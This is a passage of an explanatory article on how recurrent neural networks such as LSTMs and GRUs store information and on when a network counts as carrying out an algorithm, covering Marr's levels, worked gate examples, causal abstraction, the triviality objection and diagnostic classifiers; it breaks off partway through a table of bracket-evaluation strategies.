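# Explaining what a recurrent neural network computes and how it stores information

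## What do the two kinds of explanation say, and how does a recurrent network remember?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as text, speech or pen strokes, one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. At each item, the network combines the new input with its current state to produce a new state and usually an output. The state has a fixed size while the sequence can have any length, so the state has to summarize everything so far. The best-known design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). Engineers train a recurrent network by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs fit a body of examples. No one specifies what method the trained network will follow or which of its numbers will hold what information, so researchers have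 to work this out after training.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After reading "the boy near the cars", an LSTM language model must give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", because the verb has to agree with "boy", four words back, rather than with the nearer plural noun "cars". *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied sentences of this form in a network that had learned from Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement.

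Suppose the network chooses the correct verb form. An algorithmic-level explanation would be that the network stores the number of the subject (singular or plural), keeps it while reading the intervening words, and uses it to choose the verb form. An implementation-level explanation would be that one unit takes on a certain value at "boy", its gates hold that value through "near the cars", and its outgoing weights then raise the scores of singular verbs. Both can be true of the same network reading the same sentence. The algorithmic-level explanation describes the variables and steps without specifying where they are in the network, while the implementation-level explanation identifies the units, gates, weights and patterns of activity that hold those variables and carry out those steps.

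### Marr's three levels

The vocabulary comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what a device does and why. The cash register adds, and Marr derives this from four requirements of a fair bill that together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level describes how the input and output are represented and the procedure that turns one into the other. For example, the register could use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation level describes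 how the procedure is physically carried out, which may be entirely different for the wires of the register and a child with a pencil, even if both follow the same procedure.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to trained networks, with an example close to that of the boy and the cars. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it locates the subject, identifies its number and then finds the corresponding verb form is algorithmic. The claim that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about implementation.

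The computational claim doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses. A network that carried forward the number of the first noun would also produce "greets" here, and Lakretz and colleagues report that earlier researchers had suspected LSTMs of using roughly that shortcut. The shortcut would fail on "near the cars the boy greets", where the first noun is not the subject. Such mistakes help identify the algorithm because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He used such failures in human vision to reject one of his own algorithms as an account of how the brain sees depth.

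Marr was more guarded about recordings from nerve cells. These belong mainly to the implementation level, and he advised "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from them, especially without a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent. A researcher who reads values off the units of an LSTM is in much the same position, but can inspect every activation and weight. Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely", and researchers still disagree about how loosely.

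Marr's bottom level is hardware. Taken literally, this would make an LSTM's implementation the processor it runs on. Describing the processor doesn't help explain how the network handles verbs, because the network would make the same predictions on another chip, apart from small rounding differences. An older version of the scheme fits better. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) lists four levels, including one between the algorithm and the hardware at which the algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". Units, gates and weights are mechanisms in this sense.

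The boundary between algorithm and implementation also depends on the system under study. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) treats a neural network as implementation when the system is an agent that plays Atari games, but as the algorithm when the system is an image-processing network by itself, with the chips as the implementation. Here the system is one trained recurrent network and the aim is to discover its algorithm, so "implementation" means the units, gates and weights.

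How a network stores information is a question about representation, which Marr puts on the same level as the algorithm because the choice of representation determines which operations are easy. He defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does this. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse.

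In a neural network, Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels overlap. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy recurrent network whose state is two numbers. It adds 1 to the first for every approving word ("great", "nice") and 1 to the second for every disapproving word ("awful", "bad"), so after "great nice awful" the state is (2, 1). A second network could store the total and the difference instead, giving (3, 1). The two states carry the same information, but in the second network the sign of one unit shows whether approving words outnumber disapproving ones, while in the first a later step has to compare two units. By Marr's definition this is a difference in representation, and therefore algorithmic, but it is also a difference in what each unit holds, and therefore a matter of implementation. Explaining how a network stores information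 thus involves both levels, since which variables it keeps and in what form is algorithmic, while which units hold them and which weights keep them there is implementation.

### The update equations

Every recurrent network follows one scheme:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before that input, $h_t$ is the hidden state after it, and $F$ is an update rule that stays the same at every step. If the input is a word, $x_t$ is its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. Cotterell and colleagues compare a recurrent network to a finite-state machine, which has finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol. The two are similar, except that a recurrent network's state is a point in a continuous space and the number of possible states may be infinite.

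Designs differ in $F$. The simple recurrent network, or Elman network, uses

$$h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + V x_t + b)$$

If the network has $D$ units and each input has $R$ numbers, then $U$ is a $D \times D$ matrix of weights from the old state to the new one, $V$ is a $D \times R$ matrix of weights from the input, and $b$ is a vector of $D$ constants called biases. The function $\tanh$ acts on each unit separately and squeezes its value into the range −1 to 1. Other squeezing functions also work.

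The weakness of this rule is that $U$ acts on the old state in the same way whatever the new word is. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described the resulting conflict for a unit that should switch on at one input and stay on. The same incoming weight has to let the important input in and keep later, irrelevant inputs out. Similarly, the same outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value at the right moment and keep it from disturbing other units the rest of the time.

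Training a network to remember over many steps is also difficult. To teach the network that "boy" matters for a verb many words later, the training procedure sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squeezing function. The slope of the logistic function, a common choice at the time, never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks exponentially along any path where the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. With a weight of 2, each step at least halves the signal, and after twenty steps at most a millionth of it remains.

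The LSTM answers both problems with a second memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates. In the form that is now usual its equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(U^i h_{t-1} + V^i x_t + b^i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(U^f h_{t-1} + V^f x_t + b^f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(U^o h_{t-1} + V^o x_t + b^o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(U^g h_{t-1} + V^g x_t + b^g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
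\end{aligned}
$$

The superscripts on $U$, $V$ and $b$ are labels, not powers, and show that each line has its own weights. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates, with one value for each unit, and $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content that may be stored. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate gets its name because its value multiplies another value, so a gate at zero cuts off the flow and a gate at one lets all of it through.

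The network remembers mainly through the line for $c_t$, which carries the old cell state into the new one by a single multiplication. No matrix mixes it with other units, so whatever a unit has in its cell stays in that unit. The 1997 design had no forget gate, so the multiplier was always exactly 1 and the error signal could travel back along this path without shrinking. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that their networks could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

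Later researchers added the forget gate so that the network could reset itself (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015, *LSTM*). To test how much each component matters, Greff and colleagues changed one part of the LSTM at a time and trained the variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 runs. They found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the $\tanh$ in the last line) were the most critical parts.

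An LSTM therefore passes two vectors from each step to the next. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls $h$ the "fast" state, because the network completely recomputes it at every step, and $c$ the "slow" state, because it keeps part of its old value.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simplified relative with only one state vector:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(U^r h_{t-1} + V^r x_t + b^r) \\
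z_t &= \sigma(U^z h_{t-1} + V^z x_t + b^z) \\
g_t &= \tanh(U^g (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + V^g x_t + b^g) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot g_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ combines the roles of the input and forget gates. A GRU unit keeps its old value when $z_t$ is near 1 and replaces it with the candidate when $z_t$ is near 0. Because the shares of the old value and the candidate always add up to one, the unit can take in new content only to the extent that it discards the old. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU has no output gate, so the rest of the network has access to whatever a unit stores at every step.

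To turn a state into a prediction, a language model computes

$$p(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}(E h_t)$$

where the matrix $E$ has one row of weights per word in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by $h_t$ gives that word's score, and the softmax function exponentiates all the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become probabilities. Many networks stack two or more recurrent layers. The hidden state of the lower layer then serves as the input $x_t$ of the layer above, and only the top layer feeds $E$.

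Researchers have used recurrent networks for language modelling, speech recognition, handwriting, translation and music. Cotterell and colleagues present them alongside the transformer, the other common architecture for neural language models. They say the main practical handicap of recurrent networks is that $h_t$ depends on every earlier state, so a computer must calculate the states in order and cannot easily spread the work over many processors.

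### One unit through one sentence

The example below shows how the gates of a single LSTM unit work as it processes "the boy near the cars". The gate and candidate values are all invented, but their pattern follows the solution that Lakretz and colleagues set out for a unit that has to carry a subject's grammatical number past another noun. The units they found in their network come close to this solution. A positive value stands for singular and a negative value for plural. The cell starts at 0.30, a value left over from earlier text.

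| Word read | Forget $f$ | Input $i$ | Candidate $g$ | Output $o$ | Cell $c$ | Hidden $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The unit stores a new value at "boy". The forget gate is almost shut, which clears most of the old value, and the input gate is almost fully open, so the new cell value is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.87. At "near" and "the", the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate is close to 0, so the value falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. (Over longer stretches, even a forget gate of 0.98 loses too much, because only about 13 per cent of the value would remain after a hundred steps.) The output gate is nearly shut at all three words, so the rest of the network receives a hidden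 value of 0.03 or 0.04 and the stored number has almost no influence on the predictions.

At "cars", the unit ignores the new input through one gate and releases its stored value through another. The candidate is −0.90, since "cars" is plural, but the input gate lets in only a fiftieth of it and the cell ends at 0.80. If the gates had kept the values they had at "boy", the cell would have gone to −0.81 and the verb would have come out plural. The network must also predict the next word at this step, and that word may well be the verb, so the output gate opens and the hidden value jumps to 0.63. If the unit's weight in $E$ is 2 for "greets" and −2 for "greet", the unit adds 1.26 to the score for "greets" and subtracts 1.26 from the score for "greet". With everything else equal, softmax then makes "greets" about twelve times as probable as "greet".

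The table doesn't show why the gates open and close when they do. "Boy" and "cars" are both nouns, so a gate that responded to every noun would open at both. Each gate value depends on the current word and, through one row of the matrix $U$, on the hidden values of all the units in the layer. To distinguish a subject from a noun inside a phrase, the gates need information about the structure of the sentence so far, which other units have to supply. An implementation-level explanation therefore has to cover the units and weights that control the gates, as well as the unit that holds the number.

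### What the weights store and what the state stores

A recurrent network stores two kinds of information. It learns facts about English during training, such as that "boy" is a singular noun, and stores them in its weights and embeddings, which stay fixed once training ends. Its state changes with every word and holds facts about the current input, such as that the subject of the sentence is singular. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called the slowly changing weights long-term memory and the activations short-term memory, and an LSTM is a network whose short-term memory lasts a long time.

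In the network that Lakretz and colleagues examined, the state is much smaller than the set of weights. The network has two recurrent layers of 650 units each and represents each input word as an embedding of 650 numbers. By the equations above, the recurrent layers contain about 6.8 million weights and biases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the input embeddings and the output matrix add some 65 million more. Everything the network retains about the text so far has to fit into its state, which consists of one hidden and one cell value per unit, or 2,600 numbers in all.

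The two stores depend on each other. A cell value of 0.80 means "singular" only because the weights produce positive values at singular subjects and later turn a positive value into a higher score for "greets". With other weights, 0.80 could mean something else or nothing. Gate values are also activations, which the network recomputes at each step using a rule stored in the weights. Resetting the state to its starting value erases what the network has stored about the current sentence, but not what it has learned about English. Changing a weight can alter how the network handles every later sentence.

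### Probes, ablations and interchange interventions

Most of the evidence about what a state holds, and what the network does with it, comes from three methods.

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a simple model that researchers train to predict a chosen variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about that variable, but Lakretz and colleagues caution that this is only indirect evidence about how the network processes sentences.

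In an ablation, researchers fix a unit's activation, usually at zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit of their network, one at a time, and measured how often it still preferred the correct verb form.

In an interchange intervention, researchers copy part of the state from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. To test the unit in the table, they would run the network on "the boys near the cars", copy the unit's cell value after "near" into the same point of the run on "the boy near the cars", and expect "greet" to become more probable than "greets".

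## When does a network count as carrying out an algorithm?

The swap between "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars" rests on the assumption that a positive cell value in one unit stands for a singular subject and a negative value for a plural one. Any claim that a network follows an algorithm needs such an assumption for every state the network can be in, and is true only if the assumption holds at every step of every run.

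### The condition on the state map

Suppose the proposed algorithm keeps a state $s$ and updates it with a rule $D$, so that $s_t = D(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. The network updates its hidden state with its own rule $F$. (For an LSTM, $h$ here stands for the hidden and cell states together, since the next step depends on both.) A state map $m$ assigns to each hidden state the state of the algorithm that it supposedly realises. The network carries out the algorithm under $m$ if

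$$m(F(h, x)) = D(m(h), x)$$

for every hidden state $h$ that the network can reach and every input $x$, and if $m(h)$ is enough to determine the network's output.

The left side of the equation applies the network's step and then the map. The right side applies the map to the old state and then the algorithm's step. The two sides must give the same result. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls a map with this property consistent. If the network's starting state also maps to the algorithm's starting state, agreement on single steps is enough for agreement on whole sequences, because the states correspond after the first input, then after the second, and so on.

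The output requirement excludes empty explanations. Without it, an algorithm with one state would fit every network, because a map that sends all hidden states to that state satisfies the equation. For a language model, the requirement must cover only part of the output. Whether the subject is singular or plural does not determine the probability of every word in the vocabulary, so a claim about subject-verb agreement concerns only the choice between the verb forms.

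### Two units that compute parity

A small example can be checked completely. The task is to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The obvious algorithm keeps one variable, the parity, leaves it alone at a 0 and flips it at a 1. The network has two units, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a' &= \text{step}(a - b + x - 0.5) \\
b' &= \text{step}(a - b + x - 1.5)
\end{aligned}
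$$

The function step gives 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. The state map is $m = a - b$, where 0 means even and 1 means odd, and the network outputs "odd" when $a - b$ is above 0.5. The network behaves as follows on the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Input $x$ | Old $a - b$, plus $x$ | New $a$ | New $b$ | $m = a - b$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
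| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | even |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |

Both units receive the same sum, the old parity plus the new input. Unit $a$ switches on when the sum is 1 or 2, and unit $b$ only when it is 2. The difference $a - b$ is therefore 1 exactly when the sum is 1, which is when the new parity is odd.

The network visits three states, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). It never visits (0,1), because any sum that switches $b$ on also switches $a$ on. The algorithm has two states, so two of the network's states must correspond to the same one. These are (0,0) and (1,1), which both mean "even". They differ in whether the latest input was a 1, but this doesn't affect what happens afterwards, since $a - b$ is 0 in both.

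Three states and two inputs give six cases to check. From either even state, (0,0) or (1,1), an input of 0 leads to (0,0), which is even, and an input of 1 leads to (1,0), which is odd. From (1,0), an input of 0 leads back to (1,0), and an input of 1 leads to (1,1), which is even. The condition holds in all six cases, so the network computes parity in this way for sequences of any length.

The network also carries out a three-state algorithm, which splits the even state in two according to whether the last input was a 1. The two-state description is consistent with this one but leaves out that detail.

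One run has read 1 and is in state (1,0), and another has read 1, 1 and is in state (1,1). Copying the values of both units from the first run into the second makes the second output "odd" and process later inputs as if it had read an odd number of 1s. The condition guarantees this because it covers every reachable state, however the network got there.

Copying $a$ alone from a run in (1,1) to a run in (0,0) puts the receiving run in (1,0), so it outputs "odd" although both runs were even. Copying $a$ in the opposite direction produces (0,1), a state that never occurs naturally. The output is still "even", but if the next input is a 1, the network moves to (0,0) and outputs "even" again, whereas the algorithm gives "odd". The network stores parity in the relation between the two units.

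Fixing $b$ at zero turns the rule for $a$ into $a' = \text{step}(a + x - 0.5)$. Unit $a$ then switches on at the first 1 and never switches off, so the network computes whether a 1 has appeared yet. On the sequence above, it outputs "odd" at all four steps and is wrong at the second and third. Fixing $a$ at zero instead leaves a network that always outputs "even", because $b$ can no longer switch on. Checking whether a 1 has appeared is a valid algorithm, but the intact network does not carry it out, which is one reason for caution with ablations.

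### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general form of this test. They treat the network and the algorithm alike as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables, and an intervention replaces one or more of the rules, in the simplest case with a constant. Comparing a network $N$ with an algorithm $A$ takes two maps. The map $\tau$ translates the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

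$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $\text{Run}(N_i)$ stands for the values that all the variables take when the network runs under intervention $i$. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

We recover the condition on the state map by writing the recurrent network out step by step, with variables $h_1, h_2, h_3, \ldots$, and letting $\tau$ apply $m$ to each. Replacing $h_2$ with a reachable state $h$ then corresponds to replacing $s_2$ with $m(h)$.

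Geiger and colleagues call an abstraction constructive when the algorithm's variables correspond to separate groups of network variables. They show that such an abstraction can always be broken down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. The parity map merges the variables $a$ and $b$ into one and then merges the values (0,0) and (1,1). It drops no variables, but an explanation of agreement in an LSTM with 1,300 units would have to drop most of the units.

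The general form is needed because most algorithms keep more than one variable. Copying the whole state cannot show that a network stores two variables separately, because it transfers both at once. For example, the toy sentiment network stores the total number of approving and disapproving words, $t$, and the number of approving words minus the number of disapproving words, $d$. After two approving words and one disapproving word, its state is (3, 1). In another run, after five approving words and no disapproving ones, its state is (5, 5). To transfer only the number of approving words from the second run to the first, a researcher has to convert each state to the two counts, $(t+d)/2$ and $(t-d)/2$, replace 2 with 5, and convert back. The result is (6, 4), in which both units have changed and neither has its value from the second run.

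Such a conversion is a translation, meaning an invertible change of variables made before the variables are grouped. Trained networks usually seem to need one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to take two pairs of objects and judge whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. An earlier study found no set of neurons that held "the first pair is the same" as a variable, but the variable did appear after a rotation of the activation space. The method, distributed alignment search, leaves the network unchanged and uses gradient descent to look for the rotation under which interchange interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts.

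### Approximate agreement

Trained networks have graded activations and make mistakes, so the condition rarely holds without exception. Researchers usually measure how closely it holds with interchange intervention accuracy. They copy the value of one variable from a source run into a base run, in both the network and the algorithm, and calculate the proportion of trials in which the two give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

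The parity network has three reachable states, which make nine pairs of base and source. Copying both units gives the right output for all nine pairs. Copying $a$ alone gives the right output for six, a score of 67 per cent, which a reader could mistake for partial support for the false claim that $a$ holds the parity. The score also depends on the choice of inputs. On sequences with at most one 1, the network visits only (0,0) and (1,0), and copying $a$ alone gives the right output for all four pairs.

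In recurrent networks, errors can also build up from step to step. Suppose a network updates its parity correctly in 99 steps out of 100, with the mistakes falling at random. After 100 steps it holds the right parity only about 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. High accuracy on single steps is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on long sequences, unless the network can correct its mistakes.

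Another approach is to find a set of inputs on which the condition holds exactly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) did this for BERT, a transformer language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among 1,000 examples, it linked each pair for which copying a variable worked in both directions. In any group where every example is linked to every other, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. For almost all of the algorithm's variables, such groups contained a significant number of examples. But the study tested the variables one at a time, so its results do not establish that BERT runs the whole algorithm on any one group.

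Researchers should sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm that fits a network imperfectly to one that fits it exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that fits the same-or-different algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. But only someone who prefers the simpler algorithm can say that the network has made a mistake, or that its internal state misrepresents the pair.

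### The triviality objection

So far the state map has been simple, like $a - b$, but the condition doesn't require that. If any map is allowed, an argument with four premises concludes that a great many networks carry out a great many algorithms that nobody would want to attribute to them.

1. A network carries out an algorithm whenever some state map satisfies the condition.
2. Any function from hidden states to algorithm states can serve as the state map, however complicated.
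3. The network is in a different hidden state after every different input sequence.
4. The network gives the outputs that the algorithm would give.

By premise 3, each reachable hidden state results from exactly one input sequence. Premise 2 lets us define $m(h)$ as the algorithm's state after the sequence that produces $h$. When the next input $x$ arrives, the network moves to the hidden state for the longer sequence, and $m$ maps that hidden state to the algorithm's state after the longer sequence, which is $D(m(h), x)$. The equation therefore holds, and the outputs match by premise 4. By premise 1, the network carries out the algorithm, and the same reasoning applies to every other algorithm with the same outputs.

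The argument is valid. To see how much it lets in, consider a network with a single unit that starts at 0 and follows the rule

$$h' = \frac{h + 1 + x}{3}$$

This unit's value, written in base three, lists the inputs with the latest first, using the digit 1 for an input of 0 and the digit 2 for an input of 1. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, its value is 0.2122 in base three, or about 0.877. Let $m$ be the map from this value to whether its number of 2s is odd. This map satisfies the equation for parity at every step and for every input. Under a different map, the same unit tracks whether any input has been 1, and under another it counts the 1s modulo 7.

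If the output layer is powerful enough to compute the parity from $h$, the network also gives the right outputs. It would then meet the full condition for the parity algorithm, although it doesn't update a parity at any step. The output layer does all the network's counting at the end, and the map does the same counting again.

Putnam and Searle raised this objection, which predates the study of trained networks, against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun, and someone can label these states afterward with the successive states of any program. If such a labeling is enough to run the program, the rock runs it. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain that Putnam and Searle assumed a computation is a sequence of states without parts, and placed almost no restrictions on how physical states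 are matched to a program's states.

Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have parts, that each part must correspond to a distinct part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among the physical parts must mirror those in the computation. Many philosophers also require the match to hold for inputs the system could have received but didn't. This rules out the rock, whose labels cover only its actual history, but not the recording unit, which satisfies the equation for every possible input.

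*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that requiring the network to have parts that match the algorithm's does not solve the problem either. It proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any feedforward network, even when the test replaces the algorithm's variables individually. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, given suitable activations. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer. It must also solve the task.

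The proof builds an invertible map for each layer. Since a layer retains everything about the input, the map can rearrange the layer's activations so that one coordinate holds the algorithm's variable and the others hold the rest. When a researcher swaps the value of that coordinate, the inverse map must convert the result back into ordinary activations. Each possible output has some set of activations that produces it, so the map can be defined to return a set that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. This works only because the algorithm's answers are built into the map, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

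Their experiments tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In a small three-layer network trained on the same-or-different task, linear maps succeeded in the early layers but did much worse in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network kept its variables, but it disappeared with non-linear maps, which were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even before the network was trained.

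The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because random models don't satisfy its last assumption. The only explanation I can see is that the map was doing the task instead of the model.

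The any-algorithm claim did not fully hold in practice. One algorithm for the same-or-different task, which copies the first object into a variable, stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the first object seemed to be recoverable from the activations.

The objection does not apply to the parity network, because premise 3 is false of it. The network is in state (1,0) after the sequence 1 and also after the sequence 1, 0. The last input differs between the two, so the network does not store it under any map. Nor can any map make the network count 1s modulo 4, which takes four states. A network can realise only those algorithms that need none of the information it has discarded. LSTMs discard information less completely. Their gates never quite reach 0, and in the worked example a trace of 0.015 from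 earlier text was still in the cell after "boy". A sufficiently contrived map could use such traces.

### More than one explanation with simple maps

More than one explanation can remain even after we ban contrived maps. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny feedforward network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is the parity of two inputs. They then searched exhaustively for logic-gate explanations, using maps that do little more than assign ranges of activation to 0 and 1.

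One search started from the network and looked for parts that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. It found 85, and the neurons in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions succeed every time. It found 159, including some for each algorithm.

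Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

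These counts may be too high. A part that computes XOR in isolation may not be what the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might hold the same value twice. Neither possibility explains why two different algorithms both passed every interchange test in one network. It is unknown how far this carries over to large networks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working parts.

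### Restricting the state map

Most responses to these results reject premise 2 and allow only some maps. The strictest rule requires each variable to correspond to its own set of units. This makes explanations easy to check, but it would have missed the variables in the same-or-different network, which appeared only after a rotation.

Allowing linear maps as well is the most common choice. A network's own weights combine activations linearly, so a variable that a linear map can extract is also easy for the next layer to use. This rule excludes the recording unit, because no single threshold on its value separates odd from even. It also gives more believable results in the experiments on names. The largest model for which Sutter and colleagues trained maps became able to do the task at around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before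 training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that linear maps can also learn some of the task themselves.

Requiring a linear map assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do, the test will wrongly indicate that the variable is missing. Allowing more complex maps and penalizing their complexity avoids this error, but nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers debated the same problem with probes and did not settle it.

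Another proposal is to require that the parts of the network that hold the variables count as representations by a standard independent of the map. This requires a theory of representation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that the restriction belongs in the definition. They discuss a circuit for the same-or-different task that computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and separately computes whether the first pair is the same without using the result. No variable in the circuit records whether the second pair is the same, but this can be calculated from the two values the circuit does compute, so there is a translation under which the circuit carries out the step-by-step algorithm. Setting "the first pair is the same" to true then means rewriting the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this counts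 as implementation, since it gives full control over the circuit's behaviour. They do not accept that it makes a good explanation, because they think an explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

Researchers can test a map of any form by checking its predictions on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The maps did generalise to new sentences like those used in training, so testing only on such sentences would not have revealed the problem. But the result depends on which new inputs the researcher chooses, and a network might really follow an algorithm on one range of inputs and not on another.

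Longer sequences are an obvious choice of new input for recurrent networks. In standard double precision, the recording unit can store only about 33 base-three digits. Beyond that length, sequences that differ only in their first symbol leave the unit with the same value, so no map can recover the parity from it. The map $a - b$ works at any length.

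## Can the contents of memory show which algorithm is running?

A reader can check the parity network's algorithm by hand because the network has only three reachable states, but trained networks have far too many states for that. Researchers can instead list a few algorithms that would solve the task, work out what each must keep in memory, and look for those contents in the hidden state. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did this with small GRUs that had learned to evaluate sums with brackets.

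### Two ways to evaluate a bracketed sum

The expressions contain whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and a pair of brackets around every operation, as in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The network reads one symbol at a time, including brackets, and a linear output layer turns its last hidden state, which has 15 units, into an estimate of the expression's value. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs and 20 simple recurrent networks on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, using 3,000 of each length, and tested them on every length up to nine numbers (33 symbols). Most of the GRUs generalised well to lengths missing from the training set, and their error grew slowly as expressions got longer. Three of the simple recurrent networks learned nothing about the structure of the expressions and the rest were hard to judge, so Hupkes and colleagues mainly analysed the best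 GRU.

The recursive strategy evaluates each bracket completely before using its value. When a bracket opens, the strategy puts the result so far and the pending operator on a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed) and starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it removes both from the stack and combines them with the bracket's value.

The cumulative strategy adds each number to a running total, or subtracts it, as soon as the number arrives. The current sign determines which, and a minus flips that sign while a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the current sign on a stack, and a closing bracket restores the most recently saved sign. In effect, this removes the brackets and computes 5 − 2 + 3 − 7.

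| Symbol read | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored results | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: current sign | Cumulative: stored signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − | + |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − | +, − |
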